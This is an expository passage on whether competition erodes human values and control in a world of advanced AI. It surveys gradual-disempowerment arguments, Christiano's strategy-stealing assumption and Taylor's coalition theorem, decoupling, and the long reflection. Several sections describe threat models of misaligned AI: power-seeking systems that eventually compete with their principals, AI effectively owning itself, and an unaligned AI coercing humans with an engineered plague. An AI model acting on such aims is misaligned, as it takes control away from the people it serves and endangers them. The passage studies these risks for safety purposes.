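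Carlsmith doubts that intelligence would be enough to make agents see what is good and want it, even if there are moral truths and knowing them motivates people. Competition tends to reward good mathematics because it helps with science and so with power. But morality could be like a branch of mathematics in which being wrong made agents more powerful. Strong enough selection would eventually produce minds with a blind spot there, or minds that knew the truth but were too weak-willed to act on it.

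An audience member at one of Carlsmith's talks objected that these handicaps might fall on either side, since bad agents can also have scruples, taboos and fragile things to protect. Carlsmith conceded that he was free to choose the rival, and that it would be surprising if no possible set of values had any advantage over good ones. The practical question is whether the rivals people actually face will have one. He added that there may be no single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in the sea but loses to it on land. If every set of values can likewise be beaten by another, selection need not settle on one set, which makes it harder to say that any particular value will disappear.

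### Institutions that no longer need people

Most of these examples concern agents with aims of their own, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to economies, cultures and states. It argues that these institutions have served people tolerably well largely because they could not run without people. People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but also just by being needed. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Firms have to please people with money, and most people have money because firms need their work.

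AI that does the work better would break the link. As in Critch's story, firms that kept close human oversight would fall behind, and states would feel the same pressure from rival states. People would stop training for jobs they expected to vanish, making the AI harder to do without. Governments that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens, as governments that depend on oil revenue often do now. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist these pressures to eventually give way to those who do not, and this could happen even if every AI followed its instructions.

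Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture shows most clearly how competition could turn against people after protecting them. Ideas and customs compete for followers, and some spread by exploiting human weaknesses. But until now every idea has needed human hosts. A creed that ruined the communities that held it tended to vanish when those communities lost out to others, which limited how harmful a creed could be. If AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and act on them, an idea can flourish while its human followers do badly. Selection would then favour ideas that are easy for AI systems to handle. They give the example of Sydney, the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users wrote about it, their posts ended up in training data, and people could later get similar behaviour from unrelated models with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues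 regard the harm as small and the process as an early sign of this shift.

Kulveit and colleagues argue against relying on states to rein in markets, or on culture to rein in states, because harmful influence can spread between these institutions as easily as correction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to influence both law and public opinion. Using one institution to repair another can also move the problem from one to the other. If a government shares out the profits of AI among citizens who no longer earn wages, it solves an economic problem but gains power over those citizens.

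The argument is weakest on who ends up with the money. If every AI works for some human principal and does what they want, then what AI systems earn and spend still serves human purposes, as Christiano argued about Critch's companies. Kulveit and colleagues respond that AI labour may be too fast and complex for humans to oversee, and that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment, in which humans grow richer while their share of the decisions shrinks, is much more plausible than absolute disempowerment, in which humans can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy.

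Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this story makes the danger worse and that people hardly push back, though historically they have. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have used union bargaining and strikes to demand rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter law and stronger social insurance, and the Chinese Communist Party can hold back deployment if it wants to, so a uniform worldwide slide seems unlikely to him.

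Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt AI. Resistance changes the outcome if it changes what firms gain by delegating, as a law binding all of them would, but a single firm's refusal mostly hurts that firm. Similarly, if Europe holds back while other powers do not, selection between states can act on that difference. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with AI police could detect and stop unrest early. Much therefore depends on whether people organise while firms and governments still need them.

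### Why so many uncompetitive practices survive

Assadi himself points out that if competition were this powerful, we would expect it to have eliminated more of the practices that don't help people compete. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would help them compete. Old constitutions and religious customs last for centuries without any obvious advantage, and people have fewer children than they could.

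Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom might be temporary. The first is that it depends on wealth, which may not last. Economies are growing faster than populations, so most people live well above subsistence and can afford unproductive habits. Hanson calls this period the "dreamtime". Assadi told Hear This Idea that a subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are will not survive long, whereas his own opinions about Russian politics have no effect on his survival. This surplus also pays for deliberation. But if the laws of nature are fixed, there is probably a best way to do most tasks, and growth must slow as technology approaches it. Population could then catch up, and digital minds could make this happen quickly because they are cheap to copy. Assadi is much less sure about the common argument that groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually make up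 most of the population.

His other reason is that technology has been changing too fast for selection to run to completion. In the example above, the people who wanted only growth needed 480 years to go from 1% of the world's wealth to half. After one century they would have about 2.6%. If a new technology then rewarded some other trait, their advance would stop. If technology settled down, the same small advantage would have enough time to take full effect.

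Both reasons concern a distant and stagnant world, so they give Walter little cause for alarm over the next ten years. AI could bring the danger nearer by speeding up growth and copying, but that speed would also keep changing which traits are advantageous. It is also hard to tell how many practices are uncompetitive. Assadi mentions caribou hunters in Canada who used bone divination to decide where to hunt, which looks like superstition but kept the caribou from learning the hunters' habits.

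Lock-in can also protect a practice, as wealth and rapid change can. Jedlička describes how an early decision can become too hard to reverse. Parliament settled Britain's dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the same width displace more than twenty others in the United States. Such a standard survives because everyone else uses it, and it might survive even in a poor world. But lock-in protects whatever came first, including a practice that won by ruthless competition.

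In Forethought's interview, Carlsmith used a story about three fish to answer the hopeful argument that, because competition produced human beings and most of what they value, more competition should produce more of the same. A middle-sized fish exists because of a process that makes ever larger fish, and it may be glad that the process got as far as it did. But it should not help to create the big fish that will eat it.

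### Could AI with fixed goals stop the process?

Selection needs differences to act on, and Assadi suggests that AI could remove them. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and partly because writing passes on only some of what the writer meant. An AI that could do almost any human job need not die. It could keep exact copies of its goals, correct errors in them, and return to an earlier version if they drifted. If such systems did most of the work, made the important decisions and enforced the law, a civilisation might keep its values for as long as it liked. Assadi would call that future chosen if a group of humans had at some point decided the goals.

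Locking goals would stop competition from changing what each actor wants, but it would not stop competition between actors whose goals are fixed and different. The people who wanted only growth came to own half the world without anyone's goals changing, so locking every goal would not have prevented it. Fixed goals could even leave the losers worse off, because they would be unable to adapt. Something else would have to contain the rivalry, whether a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a large enough defensive advantage. Locking goals also costs money, and Carlsmith's point about drift applies here too, since a rival who does not mind his AI's goals changing can spend that money on growth.

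A principal who is still deliberating faces a further difficulty, because he does not yet have goals to lock in. Walter could instead lock in an instruction for his AI to gather flexible influence and hold it until he knows what he wants. The AI might keep that instruction unchanged for centuries, but Walter will go on changing while he decides, and so will whoever inherits the decision if he dies first.

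## The reply that AI can compete while its principal deliberates

Gail's AI already has a goal, and it isn't obvious that an AI told only to gather flexible influence can keep up with it. Christiano argued in 2019 that such an AI roughly can if researchers have solved alignment, then spent most of his essay on ways he might be wrong.

### One hundred equal competitors

Christiano starts from a harsher case than Gail and Walter's. Suppose that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The AI knows exactly what it wants, perhaps to fill the universe with paperclips, and can make every decision serve that goal. The humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. One might expect this difference alone to make the AI's share grow.

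Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the hundred competitors should expect to end up with a hundredth of the total, so the humans together should expect to keep their 99%.

The reply's weak point is its assumption that a group that has not chosen its goals can gather influence as well as an AI that has. This is known as the strategy-stealing assumption. It means that for any plan that works for the AI, humans with similar resources have one that gains them about as much flexible influence.

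The name "strategy stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. So if the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the second player's plan. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such plan. The proof doesn't involve spying on an opponent. Similarly, Christiano's aligned AI uses whatever method its rival used to find a good plan, without watching and imitating the rival.

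Wei Dai objected to the word "assumption", because the practical advice is to try to make the claim true. Christiano agreed that this aim needed a better name. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 readers estimated the probability that the claim is close enough to the truth to act on. Their median answer was 28%, and only four went above 50%. The respondents were self-selected, and some presumably doubted that anyone will solve alignment, whereas the story of Gail and Walter assumes that someone does.

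### What Jessica Taylor proved

Christiano took the argument about equal groups from the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action, and the rules then give each player a share of zero or more, with the shares adding up to 1. The shares may also depend on a fact, X, that the players do not know. The game is symmetric if the shares do not depend on who the players are, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

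Taylor's main theorem concerns a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows the probabilities with which the other players choose their actions, it has a policy that gives it at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever X is.

The proof for k = 100 follows Christiano's case closely. The coalition has at least 99% of the players, and its opponents have at most 1%. The coalition forms 99 teams, each as large as the opposing group, and lets any leftover players do as they please. Each team picks its actions independently, using the same probabilities as the opponents. The 99 teams and the opposing group are now interchangeable, so all 100 groups expect equal shares. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the opponents expect at most 1/100, and the coalition gets the rest.

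With Gail and Walter, n and k are both 2. If Gail would build in the north with 70% probability and in the south with 30%, Walter can use the same probabilities and expect half of the total.

Taylor agreed with a commenter that the guarantee only lets a coalition expect a share in proportion to its size, and a later comment showed that the share can be smaller. Suppose five players each start with a fifth of the prize and pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour hands over their fifth, and the others split it. Two players form a pair and pick one colour each. If the other three all pick blue, the pair's red player ends up with everything. If two of them pick blue and one picks red, the two red players, one from the pair and one from the three, end up with half each. So three players out of five can get no more than half. The theorem guarantees them exactly that share,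 since 60% is more than one half but less than two thirds.

The theorem provides no guarantee for a coalition with fewer than half of the players. Taylor also describes a game in which any majority can take nearly all of the prize. Each player names a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a number chosen at random. Each outsider has a 1% chance of guessing it, so the majority can expect to win at least 99% of the prize on average.

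People who want to reflect may be a minority. If most of the world's wealth belongs to principals like Gail, and they act together, the Walters will be outnumbered even if they are equally skilled. Christiano accepts this, and notes that a majority can steal a minority's strategies but not the other way round. His example is someone who prefers to work with people who share his values. A rival can do the same only if the rival's values are just as common. An undecided principal is in an even worse position to use this strategy, because he doesn't yet know whose values he shares.

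Taylor identifies other gaps between the theorem and the real world. The coalition has to know something about its opponents' strategies before it can copy them. A small group can also spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, though this does not invalidate the proof, because each team only needs to keep secrets as well as its opponents do. The greater difficulty is that good actions depend on circumstances. If Gail owns a river valley and builds a dam, Walter gains nothing by building a dam in his desert. He has to copy the rule Gail used to increase her resources, and Taylor leaves open how anyone would infer that rule from another agent's behaviour.

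The total is not fixed in real life either. Lukas Finnveden listed some consequences in a comment on Christiano's essay. One group can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets its way, and another may want its rivals to have less. Small groups also have less reason to pay for things that protect everyone, such as preventing extinction, even though they benefit just as much.

Christiano thinks a fixed total is still a fair approximation for the very long run. Most of what a civilisation could use lies around distant stars, which change over billions of years, while human choices now might speed up or delay settling them by decades. So apart from causing extinction, people can mainly affect how much weight each set of preferences carries.

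### What an undecided principal's AI should gather

Dai asked Christiano whether an aligned AI would plan for the rival's final goal and then translate that plan into one for gaining influence. Christiano said no. The AI would look for a plan that helps with many different long-term goals, and pursue resources its user considers valuable while avoiding drawbacks the user would consider serious. Even an AI that understood nothing else about its user could do this and leave the question of final goals until later.

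When the strategy is investing money, Walter's AI can copy Gail's almost exactly, by making the same investments and paying the returns into a different account. Other strategies cannot be copied this way. In a parliament with obscure rules, for instance, some manoeuvres might help one set of values and be useless to any other. Walter's best response may be to keep open the option of moving to a different parliament.

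Taylor's earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, deals with resources that suit some goals better than others. Suppose everyone knows that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, but people disagree about which. Each solar panel absorbs only one of these colours. Walter has a tenth of the world's budget for panels and no opinion about which colour the sun will turn. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green light, his AI should spend 60% of his budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones. He will then own a tenth of each kind and produce a tenth of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns.

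Suppose Gail has the same budget, is sure the sun will turn green, and buys only green panels. If she is right, she produces a sixth of the energy, and if she is wrong, she produces none. Walter has kept his relative position but given up the chance to gain on others by being right. Taylor thinks the same method would work for other things a user may be unsure about, such as how much the near future matters compared with the distant future, or which parts of the universe are most worth settling.

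The method protects Walter's share of whatever other people are buying. It helps him less if he later decides that the most valuable thing was one nobody else had kept, such as an old forest or a dying language. Dai raised a version of this problem, in which an unaligned AI might use up resources that matter for human goals, and an aligned AI that copied it would do the same before humans had worked out what they wanted. He set the worry aside because Christiano meant the arrangement to be temporary, perhaps lasting a thousand years, and to end before anyone had used most of the universe's resources. That is a good answer for distant galaxies, but forests and languages may not last through a thousand years of competition.

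### Eleven ways the assumption can fail

Christiano lists these:

1. People may be able to build capable AI without being able to make it pursue their goals.
2. Each generation hands over to another that wants something different.
3. Institutions, like AI systems, may be easier to build around some goals than others.
4. Humans are fragile, so a rival can threaten their bodies or the ecosystems they live in.
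5. A rival who changes what a person wants also changes what that person's AI does.
6. Some values may be easier to argue for than others.
7. In bargaining, a group willing to threaten destruction may win more than its size would suggest.
8. Reckless groups can use risky strategies that careful groups have to avoid.
9. Some goals may be easier to coordinate around than others.
10. Civilisations might also have influence through simulations, where it is unclear which strategies work.
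11. People want many things besides influence over the long-run future.

He considers the first the most important but says little about it because he has written about it at length elsewhere. The story of Gail and Walter leaves it out by assuming that both have AI that does what they ask. Several of the others still apply, and some hurt a person who is undecided more than one who isn't.

One difficulty for this reply is that humans are fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten humans with an engineered plague that couldn't infect it, though it would still have computers and power stations to protect. Christiano thinks the underlying problem is that "do what this human wants" is a simple instruction only while the human is there to ask. If Gail dies after telling her AI to keep growing, it can carry on without her, but if Walter dies, his AI is left with a fortune and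 no instructions for using it. Walter could name people to decide in his place. Christiano also mentions storing people and reviving them later. He thinks this would work, but that most people would be very unhappy in a world that made it necessary, and that it almost certainly won't be necessary.

Walter is similarly vulnerable to persuasion. Someone who persuades him gains the use of his whole fortune without having to compete for it, and he is presumably easier to persuade while he is undecided. If he isolated himself, he would lose the conversations he needs in order to think well.

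The last item on the list is about spending. Christiano expects someone who cares less than average about the long run to have less influence over it, but he describes this as a one-time loss that leaves the basic argument intact. Suppose Gail and Walter start with equal fortunes and Walter sets aside half of his to live on. His share of their combined long-run investment falls from a half to a third, then stays there because his remaining money grows as fast as Gail's.

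The result is different if Walter lives off his returns. If Gail's fortune grows by 5% a year and his grows by 4% after his spending, his share falls to a third after about 72 years and to about 28% after a century, and it keeps falling. So Christiano's reply works only if Walter pays his present living expenses from a fixed fund, or if his spending stays small while his fortune grows.

Dai doubted that even a one-time loss would be harmless. People who are undecided about everything are also undecided about how much to save, and after reflecting for long enough they might wish they had given the distant future much more weight. By then they would have spent the resources. Christiano shares some of this concern, and worries that people who don't understand or care about the long run will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

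A rival might also choose a strategy because decent people cannot copy it. Dai's example is an AI that makes other minds suffer while gaining resources, perhaps on purpose so that humans won't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible. Another example would be Carlsmith's power-maximisers, who burn a galaxy to travel slightly faster. Walter cannot do the same and still have the galaxy available for whatever he decides. Carlsmith regards failures of the strategy-stealing assumption as a deeper threat than races that all the competitors would like to stop.

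Some decisions may also be unable to wait. Dai had in mind speculative bargains between civilisations that never meet and can only reason about one another. In such a bargain, it might be better to commit before learning too much about the other side, and an AI that had spent centuries learning would have lost the chance. Finnveden replied that most of what an AI learns while competing, such as how to cool computers better, would be irrelevant to these bargains. If some of it were relevant, Walter could eventually replace his AI with one that had never learned it.

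The remaining kind of change is from one generation to the next. A 16th-century nobleman with very particular wishes for the future had no good way to secure them, but if he trusted later generations to be wiser, he only had to make sure that nobody did anything rash. Christiano leans towards trusting later generations, because his own values come from a long line of people who each gave way to their successors. He worries about this kind of change perhaps a tenth as much as about others. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would be making most decisions within sixty years, which would make handing over to a new generation a choice.

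Walter cannot treat every change in his values as a loss, because he is deliberating in order to change them. He needs the change to come from his thinking rather than from the competition around him.

### Decoupling

In 2021 Christiano wrote that building AI that does what its user wants is one step towards decoupling deliberation from competition. In his example, Alice and Bob are rivals who both want time to think. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want and settled their disagreements. Christiano calls this a tall order, because they would have to give up fighting and also any economic development that might put one of them ahead later. He doesn't dismiss it, but he thinks people will probably need something else in the meantime.

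Under decoupling, Alice and Bob continue to compete but try to prevent the competition from affecting their conclusions. Pausing competition is the special case of decoupling in which they finish deliberating before they start to compete.

People can already compete now and reflect later to a limited extent. Alice and Bob could spend thirty years building rival companies and plan to think about what matters when they retire. But competing would change them by then, because it pushes people to become whoever can win, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt whatever ideas spread most easily.

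AI could separate competition from deliberation much more cleanly. Alice and Bob would each have an AI that earns money for them, fights for them if necessary, and keeps them safe. Once either of them had a clearer idea of what to do, they would tell their AI how to use what it had gained. Eventually the AIs would be so much better at competing that nothing Alice or Bob did in person would affect the competition, so they would lose nothing by spending their days thinking. The AIs would have to be competent enough to protect them and to shield them from side effects of the competition, such as propaganda and sudden upheaval.

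If AI were misaligned, people could no longer leave competition to it while they deliberate. Suppose the only AI that can keep Alice in business is one that seeks power for itself. If she doesn't use it, Bob will overtake her. If she does, it will work for her for a time but eventually compete with her. If everyone used such AI, society would pursue whatever goals the most capable systems happened to have, and people would have settled what the future is for by choosing the most profitable AI design.

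Christiano expected explosive economic growth and technology close to its limits within 50 to 100 years, possibly much sooner. But he hopes that many people alive now will go on living recognisable lives during that time, talking, raising children and changing their moral views gradually, because people have most reason to trust moral change of that kind. In his view, these people would be the main thread of the human story, and their conclusions would eventually decide how the gains made by their AI systems were used.

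Christiano doesn't expect everyone to welcome this. A pause in competition shifts the balance of power, for example by making military strength worth less, so people who want a pause may come into conflict with people who want decoupling. Someone who only wants something to spread from Earth across the universe is better off if competition keeps shaping values, since it already pushes values in that direction. Christiano also has a reservation himself, because losing to others currently helps keep people's thinking honest.

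### What Walter can and cannot delegate

If Walter pauses use, Christiano's argument answers most of the case against him. His AI can buy land, build, borrow and reinvest as quickly as Gail's because he hasn't told it to wait. When he reaches a view after ten years, he should still have about half of what the two of them own.

Decoupling also offers an answer to the earlier case in which Gail and Walter both came to love growth for its own sake. They changed because they ran their businesses themselves. If Walter leaves his business to his AI, he has no practical reason to close his foundation or cut short his holidays.

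*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, takes the same idea further. An owner can compete by letting AI earn as much as possible for him without ever checking in, so competition does not by itself push people to let AI systems own property. In the extreme case, the leaders of states and AI companies could sit in a bunker during an intense economic and military contest, then take control of whatever their AI delegates had won. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among a few people, or as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess made after a couple of days spent on the question.

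The prediction of concentrated power points to a limit on decoupling. Walter can delegate because he has a fortune, but someone who lives on wages has little for an AI to invest, and will lose those wages if AI does the work more cheaply. Copying Gail's strategy would earn that person almost nothing, even at the same rate of return. Taylor's theorem does not help here, because it assumes that all players are interchangeable.

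*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the strongest case for the other side, and part of it applies to Walter. People who are uneasy about AI tend to use it less and start fewer AI companies. Those who do take part want to feel that their involvement is reasonable, so they adopt beliefs that justify it. This could happen to Walter even if he never attends a meeting, because if his AI's methods trouble him and his position depends on them, he has a motive to persuade himself that they are acceptable.

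None of this helps a principal who pauses acquisition. The argument from symmetry requires Walter's AI to do what Gail's does, or something equally effective. An AI told to stop acquiring resources does neither, so Walter's share shrinks however well aligned his AI is. Pausing for approval is an intermediate case. How much it disadvantages Walter depends on whether an AI that needs approval from a slow and uncertain human can plan as well as one that doesn't, and Dai thinks it cannot.

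Decoupling also assumes that Walter's AI can keep him safe, but it may not be able to if whoever strikes first wins.

### When the balance of power settles before the talks end

Taylor's theorem is about expected shares, so it treats a half chance of winning everything the same as a guaranteed half. If one side can win the contest outright, Walter could copy Gail perfectly and still end up with nothing.

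Christiano sees a related problem for Alice and Bob. Part of deliberating is negotiating, and what people can negotiate depends on how strong they are. Alice and Bob talk at a comfortable human pace while their AI systems compete as fast as possible, so it may become clear that one of them will be far more powerful before they have agreed on anything. Both would have gladly promised to respect each other when neither knew who would win, but the winner no longer has the same reason to do so once the outcome is clear.

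An invented example shows what they lose. Suppose each of them values a share of the world at the square root of that share, so the first tenth matters much more than the last. Suppose also that the contest will give one of them 90% and the other 10%, with equal chances. Before the outcome, each can expect a value of (√0.9 + √0.1)/2, or about 0.63. An agreement to split everything equally would give each √0.5, or about 0.71, so both should sign it. After the outcome, signing would lower the winner's value from about 0.95 to about 0.71.

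Alice and Bob could try to settle quickly, but a hurried and precise agreement might take them far from the discussion they wanted to have. So Christiano suggests a smaller early agreement. They might promise to isolate themselves, so that neither learns who is winning until they have reached a better agreement. Or they might let the contest run and promise to divide the resources long after it ends, according to a detailed prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never seen the result.

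Christiano also describes a stranger possibility, which doesn't require an early promise. If Alice wins, she could wait until technology is far more advanced and then simulate a world in which Bob had won. If she did this carefully enough, she couldn't tell whether she was the real winner or a figure in a simulation run by Bob to decide how generously to treat her. She and the simulated Bob could then negotiate without either knowing who held the power. Christiano calls these ideas pretty weird and says he has no real solution, though this problem worries him less than persuasion does.

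Gail and Walter differ from Alice and Bob in that only Walter wants to deliberate. Gail might still sign an early agreement to insure herself against losing, depending on what she values. If she wants growth for its own sake and considers twice as much to be twice as good, she values an even chance of getting 90% or 10% the same as a guaranteed 50%, so the insurance is worth nothing to her.

Even if both principals sign, the winner has to keep the promise later, when the loser can't enforce it. They could instruct their AIs in advance to honour the agreement even if told otherwise later. Each would then need a way to check that the other had done so. The instruction would also make both AIs less obedient just as one of the principals was about to control most of the world.

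## The view that competition must be limited before anyone can reflect

An authority with power over both Alice and Bob could make the winner keep such a promise, so neither would have to trust the other's AI. Several writers on the long-run future think people need this kind of protection before they can reflect safely. A good AI may help Walter keep pace with Gail, but he would still be competing in a contest that neither of them designed, and these writers want to limit the contest first.

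### Three conditions that could hold competition back

Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination (many powers agreeing to avoid practices that would give each an advantage but that none of them wants), and a strong defensive advantage, where resources are much easier to hold than to seize.

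A world government in his sense has a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere, so it could forbid things that help people compete but do harm in the long run. In the first payoff table for Gail and Walter, racing always earned Gail 1 more than pausing. If a government took more than 1 from each racer, pausing would be her better choice whatever Walter did. A singleton in Bostrom's sense could do the same without being a government.

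Assadi finds evidence both for and against a world government ever forming. The largest units of organisation have grown over time, from single cells to ant colonies and from foraging bands to superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life. National elites might gradually hand over power, though today's global bodies can do little more than offer or withhold benefits such as help with civilian nuclear power. A new ideology might also bring about a world government. Someone in AD 600 predicting which state would rule the Middle East would have studied Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

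The other route is conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar jump might take a country from 15%, roughly the share China and the United States each have now, to 95%. Even 95% might not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

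Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored compliance themselves. States have also occasionally coordinated this way, as when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Rational powers can still fail to agree, either because they hide information about their strength or because they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60/40 and avoid fighting, but the second country has to worry that the first, now stronger, will demand more. One remedy is for each signatory to a treaty to put a large sum in escrow, which it loses if it cheats. If Gail and Walter each deposited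 something worth more than 1, they would face the same incentive as under the government's penalty.

Another idea is for rivals to build "treaty bots" together, machines that enforce an agreement on everyone, but one side might sabotage the shared design. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to attempt such sabotage for an imagined disarmament treaty by writing innocent-looking code for a warhead detector. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a nuclear weapon, so a state could have claimed credit for dismantling fakes. Assadi also doubts that advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by reading each other's code. If they resemble today's machine learning systems, they may understand their code only about as well as we understand our brains.

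Agreement would be easier if people wanted similar things. Assadi thinks preferences might converge, either because many political disputes are really about facts or because careful moral thought leads people to similar conclusions. This is a problem for anyone who wants coordination before reflection, since reflection would help people coordinate. But people can agree not to do certain things without agreeing on what they ultimately want.

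A strong enough defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because each group could ignore its rivals and keep what it has. For thousands of years, the sea protected foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans from farming societies, which could not reach them. Assadi mentions a strategy in which groups with uncompetitive values compete hard until they are safe, then pursue those values. This works only if they are willing to give up present consumption for benefits that may be very distant, and if competing does not change their values.

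### A lower bound on the danger

Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions were missing. He uses this to set a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers. With invented values, the bound would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so someone who held those beliefs would have to put the probability of an evolutionary future at 21% or more.

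The true figure could be higher because a condition might hold without preventing an evolutionary future. For example, a world government might permit the race. If there were a 10% chance of an evolutionary future even with one of the conditions in place, the total would be 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.1, or about 29%.

The bound depends on an evolutionary future being certain when all three conditions are absent. If it were only 60% likely, the bound would fall to about 13%. It might not be certain, because competition could happen to produce a world people would have chosen, or fast technological change could keep interrupting selection before it finished. The formula also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. Including a 10% chance of that would lower the bound from 21% to about 19%.

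The second and third probabilities must be conditional. Strong defences make conquest harder, and so make a world government less likely. Estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results could therefore overstate the danger.

Assadi mainly wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. To push the bound below 1%, someone would need to be about 99% sure of one condition, or about 78% sure of each of the three in turn, and few people have grounds for either. But the formula doesn't show which condition to work towards, and Assadi warns that efforts to bring the conditions about may achieve little. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition may have little effect too.

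### The long reflection

If people secured one of these conditions, a whole civilisation could do what Walter wants. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are the best-known supporters of this idea. As the EA Forum's *Long reflection* summarises it, humanity should first reduce existential risk to an acceptable level, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before starting any ambitious and possibly irreversible project, such as settling space. Ord calls the first stage existential security. In the stage after the reflection, humanity fulfils its potential.

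Supporters disagree by a factor of thousands about how long this would take. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes estimates of centuries or more from Ord in 2020, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues in 2019, thousands or millions of years from Dai in 2019, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill in 2018. The estimate from Greaves and colleagues appears in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. The passage of the agenda reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) leaves open whether humanity is ever likely to reach a point where such a period would be warranted, and how anyone would implement it.

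Some people think that giving humans time to think would not be enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction* sets out the related idea that humans are currently too flawed to build very powerful technology. On this view, they lack a workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might fail. If this is right, Walter could have all the time he wants and the best AI to advise him, and still reach the wrong answer with great confidence.

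### Why security makes waiting cheap

Walter can lose his share by waiting if he has rivals, but he loses only time if nobody can overtake him. For a civilisation with a long future, the lost time matters mainly because stars keep burning and distant galaxies move out of reach.

Christiano has put society's loss from delay at around a billionth of the future's value per year. At that rate, reflecting for 500 years would lose one part in two million of that value, 50,000 years one part in 20,000, and a million years only a tenth of a percent.

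A rough calculation based on the expansion of the universe gives a figure within a factor of seven of Christiano's. Expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years. If the distance a civilisation could ever reach shrinks steadily to nothing over 20 billion years, it falls by one part in 20 billion in the first year. The reachable volume depends on the cube of that distance, so it falls about three times as fast, losing about 0.15 billionths in that year. This calculation ignores everything except expansion, and 20 billion years is only a convenient choice.

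These figures are why supporters of a long reflection put security first. If each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value, then reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is worth a wait of ten million years. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* connected this to Bostrom's earlier work on what is lost by delaying technology. Launching a superintelligence with the values humanity held in 2025 might be a catastrophe by the standards of later and wiser people, so a capable society would be willing to wait millennia first.

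However, the billionth does not count what people who die during the wait would have gained from faster progress. That loss could matter more, and it is serious for anyone who cares most about people now alive.

The wait also has to be safe. Suppose each year of reflection carried a one-in-a-million chance of permanent collapse or tyranny. Over 50,000 years the chance would be about 5%, roughly a thousand times the loss from the delay itself. So the acceptable annual risk is extremely low if reflection is to last as long as some supporters want.

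Christiano expects global coordination before anyone settles space, which would make it possible to wait with little loss where the most resources are at stake. But he doubts that even ten years of human deliberation is realistic. Even when a delay would do negligible harm to civilisation as a whole, each government, firm or person can still have strong reasons not to wait.

Reaching security may also require people to make the kind of choice they were supposed to reflect on first. A world government, for example, might be impossible to undo, so people who created one would have settled one of the largest questions about the future before reflecting on it.

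### Hanson's objection, and the replies

Hanson thinks a long reflection would require far more than its supporters admit. In the excerpts that open *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that ordinary social change comes from many small local choices that are correlated across people and over time. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would take enormous resources, even if it were possible in principle. Nobody decides on these changes, and they happen all the time. Preventing them for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

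He adds that people living under such a regime would get used to a static world in which everyone discusses values, and many would come to think it proper or even ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could block the attempt, and the reflection might never end.

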